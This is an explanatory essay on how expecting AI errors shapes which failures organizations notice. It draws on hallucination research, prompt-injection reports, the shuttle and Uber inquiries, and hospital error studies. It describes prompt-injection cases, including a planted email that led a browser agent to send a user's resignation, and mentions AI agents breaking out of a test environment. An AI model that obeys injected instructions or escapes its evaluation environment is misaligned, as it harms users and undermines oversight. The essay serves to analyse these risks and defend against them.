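# How expecting failure in AI products affects which failures organizations notice

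## What it means to expect failure in an AI product

An expectation of failure is the stated or assumed belief that a product will produce some errors whatever its makers do. Companies that build AI systems express this belief openly. For example, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) says of the company's own product that "ChatGPT also hallucinates." *AI incident response plans*, a guide for businesses from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, goes further and opens by calling it "a given" that AI systems will fail.

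The belief that AI products will sometimes fail is largely correct, and customers benefit from hearing it. It may also change how people inside an organization respond to a particular error. An engineer who has heard a hundred times that chatbots make things up may treat the next case as unavoidable. Or the same warning may lead the engineer to look for errors and feel free to talk about them. No known study has tested which of these happens inside an AI company, so most of the evidence has to come from accident inquiries, hospitals, laboratories, and the incident records that AI companies publish.

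### Hallucination

Most current AI products run on a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. A hallucination is a false statement that such a model presents as fact.

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses a mathematical proof to argue that nobody can eliminate hallucination. It treats a model as a computable function *h* that takes a question *s* and returns an answer. Truth is another function, *f*, with exactly one correct answer per question. The model hallucinates if *h(s)* ≠ *f(s)* for at least one question. The proof uses a table with a row for every model at every stage of its training, a column for every possible question, and the models' answers in the cells. It defines *f* to differ from the first model's answer to the first question, the second model's answer to the second question, and so on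 down the diagonal, so every model is wrong on at least one question. A small change to the construction makes each model wrong on infinitely many questions. The proof holds for any amount of training data and any model size, so increasing either cannot prevent these errors.

This result is weaker in practice than it sounds, because the proof uses a ground truth constructed specifically to defeat the models and gives no error rate for the questions people actually ask. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover hallucinations on problems within a model's computational reach, that it doesn't apply to a model that can consult an outside database, and that a model that never answers never hallucinates.

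That last concession is where Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, come in. They too prove that errors are unavoidable, but only for a base model, meaning one fresh from the first stage of training, before developers refine it. Their bound is

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The misclassification rate is how often the model, used as a judge, would mistake a false statement for a valid one or the reverse. V is the set of valid statements and E is the set of plausible false ones, so the fraction |V|/|E| is small when there are many more plausible false statements than valid ones. The term δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, and ordinary training keeps it small. Birthdays are an example of facts that follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the result implies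 that the base model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are no longer inevitable after that first stage. A program that answered only from a fixed list of questions and answers or a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Finished products still do, they argue, because developers tune them to do well on tests that reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* with each question, giving one point for a right answer and nothing for abstaining, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong one. Guessing then raises the expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds *t*. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so an answer given with 80% confidence has an expected score of 0.8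 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, and the model would score better by abstaining.

Two OpenAI models from 2025 suggest that a model can give far fewer wrong answers by declining to answer more often. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The models differ in other ways too, so willingness to abstain doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, OpenAI concluded flatly that hallucinations are not inevitable, "because language models can abstain when uncertain."

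The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. Xu and colleagues consider a general problem solver that must eventually answer unfamiliar questions, whereas Kalai and colleagues allow it to decline. A product that declined every question would have no users, so any useful product will probably hallucinate sometimes, though its makers can change the rate considerably. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) take roughly this middle position in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. A month after Kalai's paper, *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) again argued for inevitability. The simple claim that hallucinations are inevitable spreads most easily. A library guide at Illinois Tech tells students "we now know" this, although its first reference is the paper by Kalai and colleagues, which argues the opposite.

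### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material an AI system reads, and the system follows them. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve the application. The people responsible for defending against prompt injection argue that the problem is permanent because of how the models work.

On 8 December 2025, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C, one of its technical directors. He compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can stop SQL injection completely because a database can keep commands separate from data, but a language model processes everything it is given as text from which to predict more text,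 so prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated". David C advised developers to limit what a system can do if it is fooled, to log its activity, and to consider not using a language model at all if they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

Two weeks later, OpenAI published *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about a browser in which an AI agent clicks and types on the user's behalf. OpenAI conceded that prompt injection, much like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and gave this as a reason to keep searching for attacks. It had trained an automated attacker, which found, among other things, that a planted email could make the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

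Statements from 2026 still describe prompt injection as unsolved, but they report much lower failure rates. In June, Poireault's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026) reported that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software-security organization, had called it an "unresolved problem". In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) described a stronger automated attacker whose direct injections succeeded against the new model GPT-5.6 Sol only 0.05% of the time. Attacks hidden in content that an agent processes succeeded more often, averaging 3.77% against the same model according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI also kept finding new threats that broke existing models as it scaled up the search. Prompt injection was still considered "not fully solvable" after a year in which the failure rate fell a great deal, so an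 organization can infer very little from that phrase alone about how many failures to expect this month.

### Four meanings of "failures are inevitable"

People use the sentence to mean at least four things, and it is easy to slide from one to another within a single meeting.

Expecting failure in an AI product can mean predicting that some errors will occur. Wei and Heim (2026) use this sense in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They draw on normal accident theory, which holds that sufficiently complex systems will eventually have serious accidents, and conclude that governments and companies need good channels for reporting them.

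Expecting failure can also mean having decided to accept a certain rate of error. For example, a team might choose a confidence threshold of 0.9 over 0.99, or judge that the remaining risk of prompt injection is tolerable in a shopping assistant. No theorem determines the acceptable rate, so people choose it for a particular use and can change it later.

To engineers, expecting failure often means building the product so that an error does limited damage. Google PAIR, Google's human-centred AI design group, advises teams to plan for bad predictions early in development. They should work out which errors are possible and how each would harm the user, provide manual controls or a person to talk to, and change the product so that other users don't meet the same problem. This planning also helps a team check that AI is the right technology for the job. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist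 prompt injection* (2026) applies the same thinking to attacks, and compares an AI agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will fool the worker, so the company caps the refund. Cyber security agencies from five countries gave similar advice in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. According to ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments*, the agencies want organizations to assume that agents will behave unexpectedly and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

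Then there is the explanation offered after a particular failure. A customer complains, and someone replies that the model hallucinated, as models do.

The forecast that some answers will be wrong doesn't explain why a particular answer was wrong. It holds equally whether the cause was an obscure fact, a faulty database, a recent update or an attacker, so it gives no reason to favour one cause over another. Insurers can forecast next year's house fires quite well, but investigators still have to look for the cause of a particular fire. Suzuki and colleagues make the same criticism of the inevitability theorem in their paper's subtitle, writing that it "cannot explain practical LLM issues".

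Expecting an AI product to fail can keep people from looking for the specific cause of an error. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and each time it answered two or three. The error occurred because the model receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than as separate letters. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, is designed to spell the word out before answering, and it reliably gets the correct answer of one.

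### From anomaly to correction

An anomaly is any observed behaviour that departs from what someone intended or predicted, harmful or not. Before it leads to a correction, five things have to happen:

1. Someone sees it.
2. Someone classifies it.
3. Someone escalates it, that is, passes it to a person who can stop or change the activity.
4. That person decides.
5. The organization changes something.

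In an invented case, a father asks a pharmacy chain's chatbot how many millilitres of a children's painkiller to give his daughter. He has the concentrated drops, but the chatbot gives him the volume for the weaker syrup, which is several times too large. It has been using the syrup's leaflet since an update on Monday, and nobody at the company knows yet.

The father checks the box, notices the mismatch and does not give the dose. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. He may have checked because a line under the chat window warns that answers may contain mistakes, though another parent might have stopped reading such warnings long ago. He now needs a way to report the near miss and may not have one. Wei and Heim found that some model developers offer the public no channel for reporting harm, and that existing forms do not always capture what happened.

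Suppose the report gets through, and a support worker must assign it a category. One option is "hallucination", which would fit any wrong answer, and choosing it closes the ticket. If the worker chooses "possible overdose" instead, the anomaly becomes an incident, something the organization has formally recognized as needing a response. Of the five steps, this one looks the most susceptible to expectation, because a worker can apply a familiar label instead of investigating. Written rules can have the same effect, for instance when a bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, excludes a whole type of model error. A team that had followed Google PAIR's advice would have listed overdose among its worst errors before launch, so the worker would have a category for it.

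Reporting an error to a manager takes some effort and slightly hurts the worker's standing. Someone who sees wrong answers every day has little reason to interrupt a manager about one more, and over months a whole team can come to accept what its own standard forbids. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process normalization of deviance. But expecting failure can also make errors easier to report, because when everyone agrees that the product will make mistakes, reporting one accuses nobody. This is part of the thinking behind blameless postmortems, which are reviews that look for causes in the system and do not punish the people involved.

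The report reaches the head of product, who has the authority to switch off dosing questions. IAPP thinks staff should know in advance who can make this "no-go" decision. Her dashboard shows that 0.4% of answers are wrong, within the target of 0.5%. If she takes that figure as proof that the product is acceptable, she will do nothing more, even though it counts an overdose and a wrong closing time equally. But if she and her engineers had designed the product on the assumption that failures are inevitable, they would already have built a switch for dosing questions, and she could use it during an investigation with little disruption.

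The harm from believing that failures are inevitable could be hardest to notice at the last step. An engineer who thinks of hallucination as random noise adds another line of warning text. If the engineer instead asks the same question five more times, the same wrong volume comes back each time, which random noise would be unlikely to produce. The engineer soon finds the leaflet, then corrects the lookup and adds a permanent test for it. OpenAI does something equivalent when it turns each newly found class of attack into a training target for the next version of its browser agent.

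A report has to survive every step, so modest losses add up. If nine in ten get through each one, 59% reach the end. If expectation lowers that to eight in ten, 33% do. (These figures are only illustrative, and they treat the steps as independent.)

### Two rival predictions

Expecting failure might make people pay less attention to it. If so, people in organizations that talk of failure as normal should notice fewer of the actual faults, file more of them under familiar headings, report them later and fix fewer causes. Alternatively, expecting failure might make people look harder and speak more freely. Their reports should then come earlier, include more near misses and lead to more product changes.

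The number of reports can't show which prediction is right, because a rise may mean that the product got worse or that people reported more of its faults, and a fall is just as ambiguous. The useful measure is the share of real faults that people report and act on. Measuring it requires an independent way of knowing what the faults were, such as an experiment that plants them or an inquiry that finds them afterwards. Both predictions may also hold, but at different steps. A warning could make users check the box more often but also make support staff quicker to close the ticket, and an organization that measured only the first effect would think its warning had worked.

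## What accident inquiries found about known faults

Investigators of a serious accident can read the memos, minutes and test results that people wrote before it happened, so an inquiry is one of the few ways to learn which faults an organization knew about and how it handled them. Inquiries into the loss of two space shuttles and a death caused by a self-driving car found that the people in charge had expected faults of the kind involved and had already decided how to treat them.

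### Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. A joint in one of its solid rocket boosters had failed. The joints relied on rubber O-rings to keep hot gas in, and NASA had first seen an eroded O-ring after the shuttle program's second flight.

The best-known study of why NASA kept flying is by Diane Vaughan, the sociologist who named normalization of deviance. Vaughan (2015), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a book first published in 1996, traced the same sequence through one flight after another:

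1. Engineers found a sign of possible danger, such as an eroded ring.
2. NASA formally recorded the problem.
3. Engineers reviewed the evidence.
4. Managers formally accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew.

When the damage recurred, engineers compared it with the damage they had last accepted rather than with the original design, which allowed no erosion. Slightly worse erosion looked tolerable, and after the next review it became the new baseline. Each joint had a backup ring, and because the backups kept holding, NASA waived its own requirements for the rings. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk."

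The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, argued against this reasoning, saying that erosion was a clue that something was wrong and that nobody could infer safety from it. His remarks are reprinted in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which covers the second shuttle disaster. According to Vaughan's *System Effects*, a later chapter comparing the two accidents, the commission also found that NASA's system for tracking anomalies picked up only those "outside the data base". Once engineers had recorded some erosion, more erosion of the same kind was less likely to attract attention.

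Vaughan describes several ways the warnings misled experienced people. Some signals were mixed. When a flight with little or no damage followed one with erosion, engineers concluded that their fix had worked. Other signals were weak because the damage, though beyond the accepted limits, occurred in circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them again. Others became routine because damage appeared so often that engineers took it as a sign that the machine was operating as predicted. Routine signals are the most relevant to expected failure, since engineers who had correctly forecast some damage could treat each new case as proof that they understood it.

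Production pressure and what Vaughan calls structural secrecy made the pattern harder to break. NASA needed to keep to its launch schedule partly to secure its yearly funding from Congress. Managers grounded the shuttle for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, but they would not delay launches to thoroughly study an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Structural secrecy means that the division of labour hides how serious a problem is even when nobody conceals anything. Everyone at NASA knew about the O-rings. But the senior managers who reviewed each flight depended on the project engineers' analysis, and safety staff heard about a problem only if those engineers had already called it serious.

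NASA's managers mostly followed the rules, and following them strengthened their belief that they had done everything possible to make the flight safe. Vaughan therefore rejects the popular view that they knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, she calls this view the "amoral calculator" model, in which a firm breaks a rule because it expects to gain more than it risks losing.

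Normalization explains the years of accepted O-ring erosion better than it explains the decision to launch. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against launching because the forecast was below freezing and they feared that the O-rings could fail. Managers overruled them. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the engineers did not have enough data to persuade NASA that the launch was unsafe. That defence of the managers assumes that the engineers had to prove the danger, when a more cautious rule would have required managers to prove the launch safe. The managers may well have been sincere, but they overruled a specific objection from people who knew the rings well.

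### Columbia

Parts of the shuttle's heat shield were so fragile that a thumbnail could mark them, so NASA's written requirements did not allow the external fuel tank to shed foam insulation, but it did anyway. After the first flight, in 1981, technicians had to replace more than 300 heat-shield tiles, and over the life of the programme shuttles returned with an average of 143 dents in their tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that with each safe landing, engineers and managers increasingly regarded foam loss as inevitable and treated it as a maintenance problem.

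NASA had formal labels for such problems. An "in-family" problem was one that NASA had seen before, analysed and understood, while an "out-of-family" problem was new or outside the expected range. "Accepted risk" meant a known threat that NASA could not eliminate but considered tolerable and unlikely to recur. "No safety-of-flight issue" meant the problem posed no threat to the crew or vehicle. In 1992 one NASA office called a large foam loss an accepted risk, while another said the same loss was not a safety issue. Foam loss did not meet the definition of an accepted risk, because it recurred on most flights.

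The labels affected what NASA investigated. When a shuttle came back in 1997 with 308 dents, NASA considered the number out-of-family, opened an investigation and tested changes to the foam over nine flights. It ended the investigation once foam loss had fallen to an "acceptable level", which the Board noted was the level NASA had been used to before.

On 7 October 2002, a 12-inch piece of foam broke away near the struts that joined the tank to the shuttle and hit one of the boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, which would have required NASA to solve the problem, or show that it was harmless, before the next launch. NASA had classified every earlier loss it had noticed from the same spot this way. This time, managers instead assigned an "action" that required the tank's engineers to find the cause by a set deadline. The deadline fell after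 the next launch, and later slipped past the following one, which was *Columbia*'s.

At a review on 31 October, the manager responsible for the tank argued that the shuttle should keep flying because the chance of losing foam was no higher or lower than on previous flights, and lost foam had never caused dangerous damage. The Board replied that "no higher" could equally mean "just as high", and later estimated that foam came off that spot on about one flight in ten. NASA knew of only three earlier large losses from there, too few to show that such losses were safe. Even if one in four destroyed a shuttle, there would be a 42% chance of three in a row without disaster.

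The October foam loss was classified only as an "action," so the rules did not require managers to discuss it before *Columbia*'s flight, and the review documents for that flight did not mention it.

About 82 seconds after *Columbia* launched on 16 January 2003, foam from the same part of the tank struck its left wing. Photo analysts noticed the strike the next day. They had never seen such a large piece hit a shuttle so late in its ascent, and no camera clearly showed the impact, so they asked a shuttle manager to get images of the wing in orbit. A contractor initially classified the strike as "out-of-family".

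Engineers from NASA and its contractors then tried to estimate the damage with a computer model called Crater. The foam was about 400 times larger than anything used to test the model. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick, but the engineers discounted this, partly because the model tended to overestimate damage. They still needed to know exactly where the foam had hit. On 21 January a contractor's manager told NASA that the engineers wanted images, and the NASA engineer Rodney Rocha emailed his own managers to ask whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

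Meanwhile, officials began to describe the foam strike as a familiar problem. On 20 January a manager's log compared the debris to the piece lost in October, and on 22 January a safety official reported having heard that the strike was "in-family", meaning within past experience. The comparison rested on the size and source of the foam, although October's piece had hit a booster and, by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's figures, had about a fifth of the volume. Nobody had yet obtained a picture of the wing, and NASA's most senior safety official left the decision on whether to obtain images to the shuttle managers. The Board found that safety staff "frequently accepted critical risks without qualitative or quantitative support".

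That same morning Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for images. They said no. She did not ask the engineers who were assessing the damage, and NASA cancelled its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it. According to notes the Board obtained, she said that NASA could do nothing about any damage the images might reveal. *Columbia* broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

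The effect of the label is clearest in October, because NASA's rules required an investigation for an "In-Flight Anomaly" but not for an "action". In January, several causes overlapped. Rocha had sent his request through the engineering department, so managers thought it was non-critical. The schedule was also tight, and headquarters had sent managers a screensaver counting down to a launch in February 2004. Ham doubted that anyone could help the crew. Yet in 1988, after debris hit another shuttle, mission control had quickly asked its crew to inspect it with a camera on the robotic arm. *Columbia* carried no such arm, which made outside images more important.

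The two accidents also allow a rough comparison between a fault NASA had planned for and one it had not. Engineers wrote a series of worried memos as O-ring erosion grew worse. Vaughan found no similar series about foam, and suggests this may be because NASA had budgeted for replacing damaged tiles as routine maintenance since the design stage. The contrast is some evidence that planning for a fault can make people less likely to raise it later, though two accidents are too few to settle the matter, and the Board found that foam loss had alarmed the shuttle's designers at first.

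### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found from the car's data that the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). The software switched between classifying her as "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". After each switch it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it failed to recognize that she was crossing the road.

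With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the software calculated that the woman was in the car's path and that it could no longer steer around her. It then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay, called action suppression, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, or the human operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision. By then it could not, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually before it hit the woman at 39 mph.

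Uber had good reason to expect false alarms from software still in development, but the delay also applied to real emergencies and left the operator as the main protection. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and called it a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

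Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, and had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It rarely checked its recordings of operators to see whether they were paying attention. The NTSB concluded that Uber's self-driving unit had an inadequate safety culture, with no proper means of assessing risk, too little oversight of operators and no staff with a background in safety management. The agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the actions of both the software and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem" (Transport Topics, *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture*). The NTSB also listed the pedestrian's impaired decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

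The investigators did not object to Uber expecting its software to fail. In a finding that mentions the system's "limitations and expectations of failure", they concluded that the danger depended on what backups the company had. After the crash, Uber added safeguards against the software's mistakes. It let the software brake hard to reduce the force of a collision, turned the Volvo's safety systems back on, returned to two operators and began monitoring their attention in real time.

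### Drift and normal accidents

Uber chose its one-second delay deliberately, whereas NASA came to accept foam and erosion gradually, over years. Researchers have described this kind of drift in several ways. In 1997 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described people at work as moving within a space that has three boundaries. Beyond one the organization goes bankrupt, beyond another the workload becomes unbearable, and beyond the third accidents happen. Pressure to save money and effort pushes people towards the accident boundary, which is usually the hardest to see.

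Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) examined why American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. Snook argued that each unit had adapted its routines to its own work, departing from the written procedures, while assuming that the other units still followed them. Sidney Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) emphasized competition, scarce resources, and the way each small adaptation makes the next one easier to justify.

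People can gradually come to accept faults without expecting anything to fail, but expecting failure gives them a convenient reason to accept the next fault. Luu's *Normalization of deviance*, a collection of anecdotes from software companies, describes how programmers deal with automated tests that sometimes fail and sometimes pass. Many companies use a tool that runs such a test several times. Luu asked colleagues from three companies what the tool did, and they all guessed that it reported a failure if any run failed. In practice, companies used it to report a pass if any run passed, so a real fault that appeared only occasionally could go unreported.

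In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that some systems are so complex that their parts interact in ways nobody can foresee, and so tightly coupled that one failure triggers the next before anyone can intervene. According to his normal accident theory, small failures in these systems will eventually combine into a disaster, however careful the staff are. His classic example was the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and operators had to interpret confusing and partly contradictory readings. Researchers who study high-reliability organizations dispute that such disasters are inevitable.

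Perrow's normal accident theory, which attributes accidents to unforeseeable combinations of failures, does not fit the shuttle disasters very well. NASA had years to study O-ring erosion and foam loss, and neither fault needed such a combination to become dangerous. Vaughan accepts that no organization can avoid every accident, but concludes that NASA could have prevented both of these. Someone who cites Perrow to explain an AI failure should therefore have to show that it came from an unexpected combination of failures rather than a known fault.

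### Hindsight and missing cases

Knowing the outcome can distort how investigators see earlier events. The October foam loss was, at the time, one anomaly among many on a vehicle that had anomalies on every flight, but it looks like an obvious warning to anyone who knows what happened in January. Vaughan adds that hindsight draws attention to whatever went wrong, so people tend to overlook the mistakes that NASA's reforms prevented after *Challenger*.

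Hindsight affects documents from before the accident less, although investigators still choose which ones to quote. Rocha's email is better evidence of what engineers wanted in January 2003 than managers' later admissions that their approval of the October foam loss had been a serious error. Similarly, anyone could have checked the day before the Tempe crash whether Uber had switched off the Volvo's emergency braking, whereas it is easy to call a safety culture "inadequate" after someone has died.

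Case selection is a more serious problem. Investigators rarely study faults that an organization tolerated for years without harm, so there is no count of such faults. As a hypothetical example, if NASA had knowingly tolerated a hundred faults and two of them had destroyed shuttles, tolerance would have preceded both disasters, but only 2% of the tolerated faults would have caused one. Studying only disasters also cannot show whether organizations that expect failure have more of them than other organizations do.

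The shuttle inquiries are also less independent than they appear. Vaughan worked on the staff of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which compared its evidence with her study of *Challenger* and used her term for the history of foam loss. But the Board also produced one count that did not depend on anyone's theory. It had NASA review all the available launch images, which revealed two foam losses that NASA had missed, in 1992 and 1994, from the spot that later shed the piece that hit *Columbia*. Of the six known losses from that spot before *Columbia*'s last flight, NASA had noticed four at the time. A search like this can show how many real faults an organization overlooked, but not why it overlooked them.

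### Applying the lessons to AI companies

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that the companies building the most advanced AI already face the pressures that preceded earlier disasters. It draws on *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019, and identifies four mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Example from a past disaster | What Barkett and colleagues see in AI companies |
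|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's delayed schedule left engineers having to prove that a launch was unsafe | Competition between companies, and between the US and China, makes safety work look like an obstacle |
| False assurance from prior success | Each uneventful shuttle flight made the next approval easier | Companies treat good test results and uneventful releases as evidence of safety |
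| Structural secrecy | Operators at Three Mile Island handled routine anomalies informally, so the information never reached people who could act on it | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach or influence the people who decide on releases |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the safety certification that the US aviation regulator nominally oversaw | Companies design, run and enforce their own safety evaluations |

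They mainly argue that a company can complete every safety procedure and still drift towards failure, because the drift happens through the procedures themselves, a description that fits NASA's flight reviews well. They cite the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, in which AI agents under evaluation broke out of their test environment, as a sign that the danger in AI is no longer hypothetical.

Barkett and colleagues admit that they cannot prove their case, because the full evidence of normalization appears only after the disaster it is supposed to predict. Until then, the signs they point to, such as departing safety researchers and revised safety policies, could equally come from companies that are learning under difficult conditions. They suggest distinguishing the two by what prompts a company to revise its policies, which should be new safety information if it is learning and its competitors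 if it is normalizing risk. They leave that test to future work.

The paper acknowledges other limits. Engineers can inspect an O-ring and measure its erosion, but it is often unclear whether a model's strange behaviour is an anomaly at all. AI companies are also much more aware of safety risks than NASA or Boeing was at a similar stage, although the paper expresses doubt that awareness is enough. Its cases were chosen for the quality of their records, so they illustrate how the mechanisms work, "not how often they end in failure." The paper does cite a 2023 review of 33 studies that found signs of normalization in every industry it covered, from oil and gas to healthcare. This suggests the process is common, but it also makes the mechanisms a weaker warning of disaster, because most successful companies face competition and divide up their work, and most of them never have a catastrophe.

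"Deviance" may also be the wrong word for AI products. NASA's requirements prohibited foam loss, and the O-rings were not supposed to erode, so anyone could check whether practice had departed from the standard. But companies that sell chatbots don't promise that they will never make a false statement. Barkett and colleagues recognize that in a young industry common practice becomes the standard, even if it would look deviant against a mature one. This makes their claim harder to test, because companies cannot depart from a standard defined as whatever they do.

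The term does apply where a company has set its own standard. The pharmacy chain in the earlier example aimed for no more than 0.5% wrong answers, so a rate of 0.4% is not deviance. If the rate rose to 0.7% and managers responded by raising the limit to 0.8%, they would be doing what NASA did with the O-rings. If the chain had also ruled that the chatbot must never recommend an overdose for a child, a single such recommendation would break that rule, whatever the overall error rate.

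Foam strikes are a closer parallel than the O-rings to errors that a company has planned to tolerate from the start. NASA expected damaged tiles and had budgeted to replace them. When an unusually large piece of foam hit *Columbia*'s wing, an engineer whom managers trusted on the heat shield predicted that NASA would "have to replace a couple of tiles but nothing else."

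## What field studies found where errors are reported openly

Investigators seldom get to study people who expected trouble and caught it in time, because inquiries begin with an accident. Other researchers have looked for such people in hospitals, on aircraft carriers and in ordinary companies, and their work is the best evidence that expecting failure can make an organization more alert. Most of them measured how freely people talked about errors rather than how much people expected them. Open talk is easier to observe than expectation and may matter more.

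### Drug errors in eight hospital units

In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson, who studied how organizations learn, joined a team of Harvard researchers counting medication errors in hospitals. Her 1996 paper *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* opens, according to Psych Safety's detailed summary, with a heart-surgery patient for whom a bag of lidocaine had been hung in place of heparin, which prevents blood clots. At least six health workers had shared responsibility for the patient before an evening nurse noticed. Edmondson wanted to know whether some teams are better than others at catching such mistakes, and she expected well-led teams to make fewer.

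The researchers picked eight units at random from two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators read patients' charts, visited the units every day and collected confidential written reports from staff. They counted errors that injured a patient or could have, and the rate ranged from 2.3 per thousand patient-days in one unit to 23.7 in another. A survey about leadership and teamwork went to 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, of whom 159 replied. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey answers, observed and interviewed staff in each unit and ranked the eight units by how openly people discussed mistakes.

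Units whose staff rated their nurse manager more highly recorded more errors. The correlation between the two rankings was about 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Units that rated their own performance and working relationships highly also recorded more errors. Edmondson checked whether sicker patients explained the extra errors, but adjusting for severity of illness made the relationship slightly stronger.

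She concluded that the better-led units were probably reporting more of their errors. The number of errors a unit records depends on how many it makes and what share are detected and disclosed. Suppose one unit makes 40 errors in a month and discloses a tenth of them, while another makes 20 and discloses half. The first unit records four errors and the second records ten, so a hospital director who judged units by their records would praise the manager of the unit that made more errors.

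Several details support this reading. Errors that came to light only because staff volunteered them correlated at 0.79 with how well the manager coached the unit, compared with 0.31 for errors that investigators also found in the charts. Harmful drug reactions that involved no human error showed no relationship with leadership. The blind ranking of openness closely matched the error rates, with one unit out of place. The manager of the most open unit considered it essential not to punish people for mistakes. In the most authoritarian unit, one nurse recalled feeling "on trial" before her manager after harming a patient.

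With only eight units, however, a chance difference in one or two could change any of these figures substantially. Staff answers about their willingness to report errors were in the expected direction but not statistically significant. Edmondson also acknowledged that she could not separate actual errors from detected ones. The open units therefore probably had more complete records, but her study can't show that they were safer.

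Edmondson also did not measure whether staff thought errors were inevitable. A punitive manager can believe that as firmly as a forgiving one. The units differed in how managers reacted to errors. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), Edmondson stressed that even units in the same hospital differed, depending on their doctors and nurse managers. If AI companies are similar, a team leader's response to the first person who reports a mistake may affect reporting more than a chief executive's announcement that the product will make mistakes.

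### Preoccupation with failure

Aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and air traffic control centres operate in constant danger, yet some have very few serious accidents. Karlene Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that she and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study such places in the mid-1980s. They called them high-reliability organizations.

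In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld attributed these good records to five habits, which Psych Safety's *Organizing for High Reliability* describes. People in such organizations are preoccupied with failure, distrust simple explanations, closely watch daily operations and build up their ability to recover from surprises. They also let whoever knows most about a problem make the decision, regardless of rank.

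Organizations preoccupied with failure treat any lapse or near miss as information about the condition of the whole system. They also distrust long runs of success, because these make people complacent. Weick and colleagues mention a sailor who received a commendation for reporting a lost tool, although the report led to every aircraft being grounded. An engineer who admitted a costly mistake received champagne.

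People who are preoccupied with failure and people who consider small faults normal may be equally sure that things will go wrong, but they differ over what they can learn from a fault. Someone who considers faults normal already expects more of them, so sees nothing to learn from another one. Someone preoccupied with failure assumes that whatever let this fault through could let through a worse one. In the pharmacy example, a support worker who thinks wrong answers are normal labels the dosing error a "hallucination", while a preoccupied one asks which other medicines the chatbot is getting wrong.

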